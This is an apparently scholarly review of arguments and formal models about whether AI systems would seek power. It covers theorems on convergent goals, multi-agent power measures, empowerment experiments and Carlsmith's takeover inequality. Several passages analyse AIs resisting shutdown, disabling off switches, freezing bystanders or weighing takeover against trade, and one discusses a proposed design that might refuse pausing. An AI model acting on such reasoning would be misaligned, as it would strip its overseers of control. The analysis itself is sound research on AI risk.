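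Free choice avoids the problem. Tarsney calls the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty "absolute power", and no agent in his model would prefer any other position to it. Most agents would have something to gain from it, but some would be indifferent, like the first employee, who can already get everything she wants with a veto and wouldn't give up even a day's pay for more. Nobody is likely to get absolute power, but a small change in the available lotteries makes only a small change in expected utility, so *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive.

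How useful the theorems are for predicting AI behavior therefore depends on how much power AI systems will be able to get. If some have a good chance of near-absolute power, it matters little that lesser kinds of power can't always be compared. Most such systems would be tempted to seek it, unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt had serious downsides. But AI systems may live in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful individuals are nowhere near absolute power, and where pursuing it is risky and rules out things like a quiet private life. In that case, Tarsney thinks, knowing that power is a convergent goal may not help much in predicting what those systems will do.

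*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes a similar point about the informal arguments, that they rely heavily on assuming AI systems could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to seek power faces much more complicated trade-offs.

The two senses of power are also closest when an agent could bring about any outcome. Outcomes include what people do, so the agent could get people to do anything it liked. It would have this power over them even if it had wanted power for some other reason and never used it on anyone. By contrast, a theorem-proving AI with slightly more computing power can be a little more powerful without anyone else noticing.

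### Whether the result is trivial

If power is useful by definition, a proof that agents want it may not tell us much. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs. More power would then be useful simply because of what the word means. But cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena would be useful in the same sense, and nobody concludes that superintelligent AI will pursue those. Gallow adds that power in this sense depends on an agent's ends, so there is no reason to think that an AI can have more of it only if humanity has less.

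Tarsney replies that his first two results are elementary but not tautologies. His definitions, unlike the one Gallow discusses, don't refer to a particular agent's ends. He finds the results interesting because they imply that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to become more powerful, and because they cover more specific goals, such as survival and gathering information.

The second reason seems better than the first. Anyone who has some use for birthday candles will pay something for them, so willingness to pay doesn't distinguish power from candles. But showing that surviving or learning something enlarges an agent's option set requires an argument that could have failed, and it does partly fail for resources.

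Gallow also doubts that having more options is always useful. More options take longer to consider, and other people can resent an agent that has more options than they do. Neither drawback applies to Tarsney's agents, who deliberate without using any resources and whose decision trees already include everyone else's reactions. Both could matter to an AI that pays for its computing time and depends on people's goodwill.

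To see what follows from instrumental rationality alone, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. In a one-off choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. But Gallow finds that she tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, to keep her desires as they are, and to make choices that allow more choices later. Suppose she can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow, and so on for many days. She will probably wait, because only one of her possible plans takes today's prize. Adding doors to the corridor has much the same effect.

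A bias towards having more choices isn't a bias towards staying alive, however. Gallow offers Sia a safe option, which ends the game, or a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow's point is that we have to look at the particular decision before concluding that an agent who likes having choices will protect itself, let alone attack anyone else.

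Gallow and Tarsney reach different verdicts partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow counts the choice itself as part of the outcome, so Sia can prefer to continue calculating pi rather than stop to break humanity down for its atoms. Different choices then never lead to the same outcome, and inclusion and interiority never apply. In Tarsney's model, an agent can reach the same outcome by several routes, and its utility depends only on where it ends up. Which verdict applies to an AI therefore depends partly on whether its goals will concern how it gets what it wants. Tarsney accepts that an agent with a strong enough aversion to seeking power might not seek it. He suggests that someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals should think an attraction to power just as likely as an aversion, in which case the agent might still be more likely than not to choose power. That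 seems right for someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals, but the developers of an AI system know at least what they trained it to do.

### Three notions of power

Philosophers have also asked whether the kind of power agents would seek is the kind people should fear. In *Robustness and Resource Control*, Levinstein and Rushing (2023) distinguish three notions of power.

Resource control power is the ability to allocate, withhold and generally control resources that matter to humanity. The president of the United States and the Federal Reserve both have it. Levinstein and Rushing use "resources" broadly enough to include directing what other agents do, so their notion covers both power over people and control of things that people need. But it is limited to what could affect humanity's fate. An AI could control one of Jupiter's moons, and value doing so, without having any resource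 control power.

An agent has goal-robust power when it is well placed to achieve its own goal whatever happens. Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people going to the airport by bus, only one of whom has money for a taxi. That person has more power because she can still catch her flight if the bus breaks down. The money matters only because it lets her change her plan. A chess player who controls the centre of the board has similar power. He doesn't yet know how he will win, but he is ready for most of what his opponent might do.

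An agent has goal-agnostic power if an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants should still expect it to succeed. Turner and colleagues' measure and Tarsney's rankings both concern this kind of power. The notion is useful for forecasting, but an AI has no reason to aim at goal-agnostic power, because it doesn't need to be able to achieve every goal an observer might think it has.

According to Levinstein and Rushing, an AI with a distant goal will predictably seek goal-robust power, but the danger to humanity comes mainly from resource control power. They think it is much less clear that an AI would seek resource control power. A great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving theorems needs to stay alive and have some money for food and shelter. She would cross the street for an extra $10 million, but she might not give up a large part of her life to get rich. Most people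 would accept an easy $10 million, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president, even though the president controls far more. The presidency is a poor position for someone who wants to play professional baseball or stay out of the news.

Levinstein and Rushing's other main example is an AI that calculates digits of pi. The usual worry is that it would seize chip factories and raw materials. They suggest that it might prefer to make sure there was an economy able to produce chips, improve their designs and survive environmental damage. Or it might seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to calculate pi, because filling the universe with computers could leave the project more vulnerable to rival AIs or cosmic accidents.

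The pi example is less reassuring than the mathematician example. The mathematician has limited hours to prove theorems, so beyond a certain point more money doesn't help her. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the AI could always benefit from more computers or more microbes. An AI that relied on the human economy for its chips would also have a reason to stop people from using them for something else, and stopping them would be a kind of resource control. The example shows that the most robust plan might not involve taking over, but it doesn't show that the plan would leave people in charge.

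Levinstein and Rushing think the usual argument conflates different kinds of power, but they accept that taking over could be among an AI's best options, for instance if it saw people as a threat or needed the same raw materials as they do. They recommend agnosticism because nobody knows what goals advanced AI will have, and they put the probability that an advanced AI will pursue power in an existentially threatening way at 25 per cent.

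What an AI seeks also depends on how it understands the world. *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) criticizes the assumption that artificial general intelligences, AI systems with abilities as broad as people's, will have world models (internal representations of how the world works) like ours. An AI whose model differed greatly from a human one might not pursue the kinds of power people usually worry about, or any familiar kind.

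This objection doesn't conflict with the theorems, which don't mention money or political influence. It affects predictions drawn from them, because somebody has to say which things enlarge an AI's option set, and an AI that represented the world differently might disagree. The objection is probably weaker for systems that learn from human writing and work in human institutions, since an AI that shops or trades for its users will have to represent what money does. It also isn't entirely comforting, because an AI with an unfamiliar world model might, according to the paper, discover kinds of power that nobody has thought of and so nobody is guarding.

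### From useful to catastrophic

Even if an AI sought a kind of power that people care about, it might not seek very much of it. Thorstad names the two claims that he thinks Bostrom runs together, and adds a third that is stronger than either:

1. Goal Realization: there are several things that would increase an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
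2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad thinks the risk argument needs the third claim, and that human behavior doesn't support it. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he doubts that this is only because people expect to fail, since most find the idea of ruling it rather unappealing.

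Tarsney's results support a version of the second claim, because they concern what random agents would choose and not only what would help them. But except in the case of near-absolute power, they show little about how much an agent would give up for more power. Turner and colleagues come closer to the third claim, but only with a conjecture, extrapolated from their theorems, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents in the environment.

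Thorstad finds little argument for this conjecture. The theorems most directly support the claim that many agents would avoid being switched off. That would matter a great deal if an AI were already trying to disempower humanity, because people couldn't rely on switching it off. But an AI might also resist being switched off because it wanted to go on saving whales, so its resistance wouldn't show that it wanted to disempower anyone.

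He also argues that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Suppose designers replace the single "switched off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around freely but never leave, and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem about keeping options open implies that agents will tend to go in. They may do so, in which case designers have an easy way to make AI systems safe. More likely, a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and treat them as it would treat being switched off, which would mean that the number of states was never good evidence about what it would do.

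This is a serious problem for arguments that count shuffled reward functions. It is less of a problem for Tarsney's result about interiority, which doesn't rely on a count because every agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes prefers the stronger position. However, real choices seldom satisfy the condition this result requires.

Thorstad also objects that counting the shuffled versions of an agent's goals doesn't show which goals the agent is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him want to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her would create many more shuffled versions of him that favour crime, without making him any more dangerous. In the same way, most reshufflings of an AI's goals might favour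 resisting shutdown even if its training was never likely to produce any of them. Tarsney doesn't disagree, since he says explicitly that he has given no argument that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

Thorstad accepts that training will still sometimes go wrong, but he thinks the question is by how much. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but no threat to humanity. The third claim requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or cares about something else so much that it outweighs the disempowerment. Thorstad doubts that training errors will go that far in systems that understand human morality well. As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect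 everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence that the model understood what people would want, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do given the opportunity.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others. Their measure can't settle the question, because the power of an agent in the corridor rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when it gets a second door, whether it built the door or took it from somebody else.

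## When one agent's gain in power is another's loss

An agent that wants something another agent has can make its own or take the existing one, and the choice matters greatly to the other agent. At the end of his paper, Tarsney leaves open the general question of when an agent that seeks power for itself also seeks to disempower others. He thinks the answer depends on how far power is rivalrous, meaning that one agent's gain is another's loss.

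### Power that everyone can have at once

Tarsney gives an example in which power isn't rivalrous at all. Some friends are ordering a pizza together. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would defer. Each of them can therefore get any pizza they like, so they all have absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, at the same time.

He thinks this is no longer possible when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. In that case, I can get the outcome I want only if you can't prevent it, so "power must be at least partly rivalrous".

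Each friend's power depends entirely on how the others are inclined to act. If one of them came to hate mushrooms and said so firmly, everyone else would lose some power without having changed. On a stricter definition, an agent's power is what it can guarantee regardless of what anyone else does. By that standard, none of the friends has any power over the toppings, since the others could always refuse to give way.

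Logicians also study power in games at this level of abstraction. *Representation Theorems for Actual Powers over Two-Agent General Concurrent Game Frames* (2026) sets aside the details of particular games to look for laws governing what players can bring about, although its method of proof works only for two agents. One simple law about guarantees is that if one player can guarantee an outcome, such as a pizza having mushrooms, no other player can guarantee that it won't happen.

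Guaranteed power over an outcome is always rivalrous because it is a strong form of power-despite. If an AI becomes able to get its way whatever people do, that same change leaves them unable to stop it. The clearest case is an off switch. Thorstad quotes a passage about hypothetical designers who could deactivate an agent if it began to misbehave. They have that power only if the agent can't prevent them from using it. So even survival, which seems to concern only the agent, concerns other people if they can switch the agent off.

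Tarsney concludes that an agent seeking rivalrous power will also, to some extent, seek to disempower others. This inference seems slightly hasty. Somebody who takes the last seat on a train leaves another passenger standing, but she isn't trying to make anyone stand and would be just as happy if there were a spare seat. By contrast, an AI that wants to disable its off switch aims to take that control away from people. Both AIs and train passengers can leave others worse off either as a side effect or on purpose, but the passenger's behaviour in this example is much easier to change, by adding seats.

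### Who decides

How much one party loses when another takes over a decision depends on how likely the two are to agree. Suppose a human and an AI each have a preference about whether to build a reservoir in a valley. Whoever decides always gets the outcome they prefer. The other party gets its preferred outcome only if the two agree, which has probability *q*.

| Who decides | Human's chance of getting its preference | AI's chance of getting its preference | Sum |
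|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 1 | *q* | 1 + *q* |
| The AI | *q* | 1 | 1 + *q* |

When the decision moves from the human to the AI, the human loses 1 − *q* and the AI gains the same amount, where *q* is the fraction of the time they agree. The human loses 1/10 if they agree nine times out of ten, and everything if they always disagree.

The human can lose a great deal to an AI that ignores the human's preferences, even if it doesn't oppose them. If their preferences are unrelated, and each is equally likely to favour either outcome, *q* is 1/2. If the valley has ten possible uses instead of two, and each is equally likely to be anyone's favourite, *q* falls to 1/10 and the human loses 9/10.

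Calling *q* power is a little generous, because the human has nothing to choose between when the AI decides. If *q* is 1, the human always gets its way, but only because the AI's choices happen to match what the human wants. Theorists in Dowding's tradition would call this luck. On that view, the human has lost all its power over the valley whatever the value of *q*, which affects only how much the human will mind the loss.

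The difference matters if either party changes its mind. A human who still makes the decision can learn something new about reservoirs and act on it, but one who relies on agreeing with the AI has to hope that the AI learns the same thing and draws the same conclusion.

### Who gets the electricity

Agents more often compete for a share of something than for sole control of it. Suppose a town has a fixed electricity supply of ten megawatts. The homes need four, the factory three and the hospital two. An AI uses the last megawatt to run one computing job at a time. It then expands its data centre so it can run five at once, using five megawatts.

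The table lists the two parties' option sets. "Veto" here means that people can cut the AI back to one megawatt whenever they like.

| Situation | What people can choose to run | What the AI can choose to run |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI expands | Any combination of homes, factory and hospital | Up to one job |
| After it expands, without a veto | Nothing, any one of the three, or the factory and hospital together | Up to five jobs |
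| After it expands, with a veto | Any combination of homes, factory and hospital | Up to five jobs if people leave it enough electricity, but only one for certain |

Without a veto, people go from eight possible combinations (including running nothing) to five. One of the three they lose is heating the homes while the hospital is open. The AI has not given anyone an order or changed what anyone wants.

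With the veto, people keep all their options, and the AI still gains because it can run four jobs at night, when the factory is shut. An AI can therefore become more powerful without making anyone less powerful, even when it shares a fixed supply of electricity with people. But it can still count on only one megawatt, so it has a reason to get rid of the veto and secure the other four megawatts.

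The conflict also depends on the supply being fixed. If the AI built a solar farm that produced another four megawatts, it could run its five jobs and the town would lose nothing. An AI that wanted more electricity would have to weigh building new supply against taking the town's.

In 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built an early formal model of how agents acquire resources. As Tarsney describes it, the agent's environment consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent allocates resources among the regions, and this allocation generates new resources for the next step. Suppose that people live in one region and that the agent cares only about the others. Anything in the people's region is useful to the agent only as a supply for other regions, so it has a reason to take whatever yields more resources than removing it uses up, even if it doesn't want anything bad for the people who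 live there.

Tarsney thinks that a model with such specific rules can provide only limited support for claims about a wide range of situations. The electricity example suggests why, because a modeller can make the agent strip the people's region or leave it alone by choosing how much the agent can get elsewhere, how many resources removal takes and whether the people can resist.

### Power in games

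To study rivalry directly, researchers need a measure of each agent's own power. Stavrianos proposed one in 2021 in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, under the mentorship of Alex Turner. Turner's single-agent measure averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals.

In this model, each player privately learns its goal, and all players then choose their actions independently. A player's power depends on the strategies the others are using:

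Power of player *i* = E[the highest expected reward *i* could get by choosing its best action, given the others' strategies]

Here E is the average over the goals that player *i* might have. Turner first considered defining power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. The definition they used takes the other players' behaviour as given, which makes it closer to the pizza example.

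Stavrianos proved that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' powers add up to at least that total. They add up to exactly that total only if every player is already responding as well as possible to the others, a situation called a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 if the sides match, and the second wins 1 if they don't. If both always show heads, the first wins every time and has a power of 1. But the second also has a power of 1, because she could win every time by switching to tails. Their powers add up to 2, although only one of them can win. If both choose sides at random, neither can do better than 1/2, and their powers add up to 1.

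The proof is that the most a player could get is at least what it actually gets, and what the players actually get adds up to the fixed total. Their powers therefore add up to at least that total, and any excess comes from players who could do better. Turner had expected the powers to have a constant sum in every case and was surprised to be wrong.

Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, because they stop making mistakes that others could exploit. Once nobody makes such mistakes, one player can gain power only if another loses it. Hobbes held a similar view of people in 1640. However, the theorem is about constant-sum games, in which anything good for one side is equally bad for the other, so it assumes the conflict that an argument about AI would have to establish. People and AI systems might be in that position over a particular megawatt of electricity, but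 hardly over everything.

At the other extreme, all the players have the same rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much power as it could have, but this requires some assumption about coordination. If two people need to push together to start a car, and neither is pushing, neither can start it alone even though both want it started. A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, treats conflict and agreement as limiting cases of a more general relationship, but acknowledges that it has no clean way to express agreement in terms of power.

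The reservoir example lies between these extremes. The two parties' chances add up to 1 + *q*, which is 1 if they always disagree and 2 if they always agree. When *q* is strictly between 0 and 1, the total is higher than in the constant-sum case, but transferring the decision still takes exactly as much from one party as it gives to the other.

### A human and an AI on a grid

In 2022, Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, used simulations to study the cases in between, with help from Simon Suo. In the first experiments with two agents, one agent stood for a human and the other for an AI, and both moved at the same time on a grid of nine squares.

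The human agent first learned the best way to pursue each of many randomly chosen goals while the AI moved at random. The experimenters then kept the human's behaviour fixed while the AI learned the best response to it. This was meant to represent an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behaviour barely changes in the meantime. The experimenters then calculated how much power each agent had in every possible pair of positions.

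When the two agents had identical goals, they also had identical power in every position. The human had slightly more power when the AI was in the central square and the human was in a corner than when they swapped places, because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation between their powers was about −0.5, so positions that gave one agent more power tended to give the other less. This correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, though that figure depends on how the experimenters mixed shared and unrelated goals.

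Harris concluded that, at least in the settings tested, agents whose final goals don't compete still tend on average to compete over the means to achieve them. The result is striking for such a small world, especially since the two agents could pass through each other.

The rivalry arose partly because the experiment assigned a random reward to every pair of positions, so each agent's goal depended partly on where the other stood. If the human and the AI had each cared only about their own position, neither would have had a reason to care what the other did. The experiment is good evidence that unrelated goals can be enough to create rivalry when agents care about the same things. It is weaker evidence about agents whose goals concern separate things, such as two farmers in separate valleys.

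The loss was also one-sided, because the AI's position clearly affected the human's power while the human's position had almost no effect on the AI's. The AI therefore had very little to gain by restricting the human, so it was more like the passenger who takes the last seat than like an AI that wants to disable its off switch. In a later experiment on a more complicated grid, Harris found a stronger effect after forbidding the agents to occupy the same square, which made space something they could compete for.

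Turner has since attached a warning to Stavrianos's post, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as an AI's goals, because rewards change an AI system during training and don't necessarily become its goals. This warning applies to most of this work. The theorems and simulations still describe agents that do have reward functions as goals, but they are weaker evidence about what training will produce.

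### Helping one person at another's expense

Another approach measures power without reference to goals. Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow them. Mutual information is how much you can learn about one thing by knowing another. If a woman can leave a hall through any of four doors to four different rooms, an observer who knows which door she chose knows which room she is in, and her empowerment is 2 bits. Her empowerment would be zero if all four doors led to the same room, because her choice would make no difference to where she ended up.

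Empowerment appeals to people designing AI assistants because it can be calculated without knowing what anyone wants. But it also ignores whether the available futures are good. A prisoner who can set twenty light switches has 20 bits of empowerment while still locked up. Turner and colleagues argue that their own measure gives intuitive results in some situations where empowerment does not.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to a bystander when an AI helps somebody else. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, so the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet. The assistant may lack information about the team or give their interests no weight, and it treats their lost flexibility as part of the environment.

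The paper defines an assistant as disempowering a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment over time than with a reference assistant, which in the experiments moves at random. It measures empowerment by the mutual information that results from how people actually behave, rather than the greatest possible amount. It also proves that the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander, and the harm exceeds whatever the bystander gains at other times. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it does locate the cause in what the assistant chooses, and not only in how crowded the room is.

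The experiments used randomly generated grids of 25 squares with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander each walked towards a goal, which moved when they reached it. Yang and colleagues trained one kind of assistant to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment in 100 layouts for each kind of assistant.

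| What the assistant could do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Most of these figures are less alarming than they look. They count any loss relative to a random assistant, so an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them could score around 50 per cent. Four of the eight figures are below that. The figures don't show that helping one person usually disempowers another, though even an assistant that harmed bystanders in a quarter of cases would be a problem.

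The 96 per cent result is much harder to dismiss. The assistant in that condition froze the bystander whenever the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The assistant trained on empowerment had the same abilities, but it planned for the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to freeze anyone.

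In other layouts, the assistant caused harm without doing anything so drastic. In one, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. The assistant wasn't seeking power for itself in any of these cases, but it still left somebody less able to act.

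Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user, whom the assistant was supposed to help, did significantly worse at reaching goals.

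### Making human power the goal

An AI pursuing its own goals might leave people with less power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose AI systems that make decisions by managing human power instead of maximizing some external reward. They think such systems might be safer and still very useful.

A later paper in the same line of work, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), builds the AI's objective in stages. It starts with how well a person could achieve each of many possible goals, given a model of how people behave. It combines these abilities into a measure of that person's power, then combines the measures across people and over time. The AI does not need to find out which goals people have, because it tries to keep them able to achieve a wide range of goals.

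Heitzig and Potham expect an AI of this kind to accept correction and to ask for confirmation before making irreversible changes. They think it might also manipulate people's beliefs, refuse to let people pause or destroy it, increase the inequality in power between individual people and AI systems, or move power from some people to others. They point out that it would do these things only when doing so increased total human power, and they aren't sure whether to consider such behaviour undesirable.

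I am more worried than they are about the last two. Total human power can rise while one person loses options, and other people's gains may not console that person. How bad this is depends on how the objective combines different people's power, so the later paper's emphasis on fairness seems sensible. The refusal to be paused is also troubling, because the AI would be relying on its own estimate of human power to justify taking away one of people's most important powers. If the estimate were wrong, people might need the pause button to correct it. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that errors in training could produce convenient but inaccurate models of the world, which would amount to a kind of wishful thinking.

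Any formal measure of power may also miss part of what people care about. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* warns that such measures aren't necessarily suitable targets for an AI, and gives the example of an AI that hands someone an unlabeled remote control to the universe. The owner might score very highly on such a measure and still be unable to do anything on purpose except press buttons.

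There may also be a limit to how much influence an AI can have while remaining open to influence itself. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) uses the same measure for an agent's empowerment, which is how much it can affect its surroundings, and its plasticity, which is how much they can affect it. The paper proves that the two are in tension. The people who instruct an AI are part of its surroundings, so giving it more control over those surroundings might leave less room for people to affect it. That depends on what the AI is most responsive to, since it could stay responsive to people while becoming less responsive to other things.

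### Whether an AI would rather trade

Some critics of the argument about AI risk object that an AI that wanted something people had might not take it, because lawful exchange would usually serve it better. An AI that wants paperclips could sell its services and buy a huge number of them. Fighting for them would be expensive and risky, and other AI systems might join people in resisting, because a takeover would threaten their goals too. People don't share all their goals with one another either, but most of them buy what they want instead of stealing it, so anyone who expects AI systems to behave differently needs to explain why.

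This is a good objection to the idea that conflicting goals lead directly to predation. In the electricity example, the AI could pay for a solar farm, or pay the factory to close on days when it needed more computing. Levinstein and Rushing similarly suggest that an AI might want people around to trade with, for instance because it had no physical presence and needed help with physical tasks.

Carlsmith's 2024 framework helps to clarify when trade would lose its appeal. He assumes an AI that can plan, cares about what happens in the world, and cares about a long enough period for a takeover to pay off. Whether it would then choose to take over depends on five things:

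- how satisfied it would be with its best alternative that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it would value the result of a successful takeover
- how much it would dislike what it had to do along the way
- how likely it would be to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

These fit roughly into an inequality. Let *B* be the value of the best peaceful alternative, *T* the value of a successful takeover after subtracting whatever the AI dislikes about the means, and *F* the value of failure. An AI that maximizes expected value prefers the takeover if its probability of success, *p*, satisfies:

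*p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Suppose that a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and a failed one is worth 0. If the AI can get 60 by trading, a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the AI can get 95 by trading, that chance must be above 95 per cent. Now suppose the AI also dislikes deceiving people, and a takeover would involve enough deception to reduce *T*, the value of success, to 90. If it can get 95 by trading, it won't attempt a takeover even if it is certain to succeed.

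The trade objection amounts to claiming that *B* is high and *p* is low. That is quite plausible for an AI of moderate abilities in a world full of rivals. But if an AI could take over as easily, and in as many ways, as the classic arguments assume, *p* is close to 1 and the AI can probably find a method it doesn't mind using. Even a small advantage over trading is then enough to favor takeover.

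Carlsmith also notes that *T* depends on which takeovers are available. Somebody might gladly accept a peaceful kingdom if it were handed to them, but be much less interested if they could only get it by destroying it in a nuclear war. An AI that depends on power stations, chip factories and the people who run them would have a similar reason to avoid a destructive war.

The trade objection shows that an AI might not break the law, but its lawful gains could still leave other people worse off. In the town with ten megawatts, the AI could outbid the households for their electricity. The supplier would be pleased, but the households would lose the same options as if the AI had taken the power by force. Some people who make the trade objection accept that AI systems might lawfully acquire almost all the world's wealth, and they don't think this would be very bad. But people who have sold everything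 they own may not be able to object effectively to what happens next.

Trade also protects people only while they have something to offer or somebody to enforce their rights. An AI that needs human workers has a reason to keep on good terms with them. Once it has machines that can do the same work, *B* no longer depends on the workers' goodwill, and resisting may be the only way they can still affect the AI's choice.

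### What turns an ability into a threat

An AI's growing ability to bring about outcomes threatens people only if its goals conflict with theirs. This can happen even if the AI doesn't wish them harm, since an indifferent AI may want a town's electricity as much as a hostile one does. An AI that cared about the town as its residents do would turn down its own computers before it turned off their heating.

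Given that conflict, there are two main reasons the AI might gain by making people less powerful. One is that they are competing for a scarce resource. This applies to the AI that takes farmland, even though the farmers can't stop it. The other is that people can interfere. A system calculating pi on a remote moon, using sunlight nobody else wants, isn't competing for anything, but it might still gain by disabling a switch that lets people on Earth turn it off.

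Neither reason is enough if the AI would lose a lot by overriding people. It has to find that it would lose less by taking the electricity or disabling the switch than by building a solar farm, paying for what it needs or putting up with an occasional interruption. The AI's skill matters because it can make overriding people easier, although it can also make building solar farms easier.

Under these conditions, people's ability to interfere with the AI can protect them or endanger them. If they can't interfere at all, the AI has no reason to act against them to prevent interference, but nothing stops it from taking what they need. If they can interfere effectively, overriding them is hard and the AI will probably do better to bargain. People may be worst off in between, with an off switch that gives the AI a reason to act against them but that it could easily disable.

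## Getting people to do what they otherwise would not

An AI that takes a town's electricity reduces people's power to achieve their goals without changing what they decide. Power over people works through their decisions, so measuring it means comparing what people do in response to somebody with what they would have done anyway. Dahl's 1957 paper, the source of the example of the policeman redirecting traffic, includes a method for doing this that fits some recent experiments on chatbots well.

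### Dahl's measure

Dahl thought it wasn't very useful to say only that the President has power over Congress. A fuller statement would describe four things:

- The **base** is whatever resources someone can exploit. A president's base includes patronage, the veto and charm.
- The **means** is what they do with the base, such as promising patronage or threatening a veto.
- The **scope** is the set of responses they can get, such as the Senate passing a bill.
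- The **amount** is a matter of probability, such as a nine in ten chance that the Senate won't override a veto if the President has promised judgeships to key senators.

Dahl also set two conditions, the first of which is that A must act before B responds. He imagined a corporation whose top officials comply whenever its president announces a new policy. The president seems to run the company until an investigator discovers that the head of sales had proposed every one of those policies to him beforehand. Checking who acted first would also be useful in a company whose managers approve whatever an AI system recommends, because the organisation chart would still show the managers in charge.

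The other condition is that A and B have some connection. Dahl left "connection" undefined, but he thought the condition would let researchers rule out many suspected power relations early. An AI that can't reach a person, directly or through somebody else, has no power over her, however persuasive she would find it.

The measure itself is a subtraction:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts, p₂ is the probability that B responds if A doesn't, and M stands for *Macht*, the German word for "power". Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the President makes a televised appeal and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. His power over the Senate in this matter is 0.3, even though the appeal will probably fail.

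Dahl's other main example is a student called Jones, who has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. The chance stays the same if Dahl politely asks him to read it, but rises to 99 in 100 if Dahl threatens to fail him.

| What A does | Response | p₁ | p₂ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President appeals on television | Senate raises taxes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dahl asks politely | Jones reads the book | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
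| Dahl threatens to fail him | Jones reads the book | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Father asks son to mow the lawn | Son stays at home | 0 | 1 | −1 |

In the last row, the son would stay at home if his father didn't ask him to, but he always goes swimming when his father asks him to stay. Dahl called this negative power and suggested that the Legion of Decency, a Catholic group that condemned films, sometimes had it over filmgoers. Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, describes it as a kind of spite reaction and points out that A can still exploit it. A father who knew how his son would react could keep him at home by ordering him to go swimming. Likewise, an AI whose advice people habitually rejected could get them to do something by advising against it, at least until they noticed.

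### Comparing one power with another

Dahl thought there was no valid way to add up everything an agent can get people to do and call the total its power. For example, he could get ten students to attend an exam on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable.

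Powers are hard to compare because they differ in scope, in how many people respond, and in how much they change the probability that people respond. Only the change in probability has a natural scale. Persuading 49 undergraduates to support a policy is not equivalent to persuading 49 senators, and it isn't obvious whether getting a son to bathe and brush his teeth counts as a larger scope than getting him to serve breakfast in bed.

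The strictest rule Dahl considered is that A's scope is greater than B's only if it contains every response in B's and at least one more. Tarsney's inclusion ranking applies the same idea to lotteries, and both rules leave many pairs unranked. So a claim that AI systems have more power over people than politicians do isn't really complete unless it specifies which people and which responses. An AI might be very good at getting strangers to give to charity but unable to get a general to hand over a launch code.

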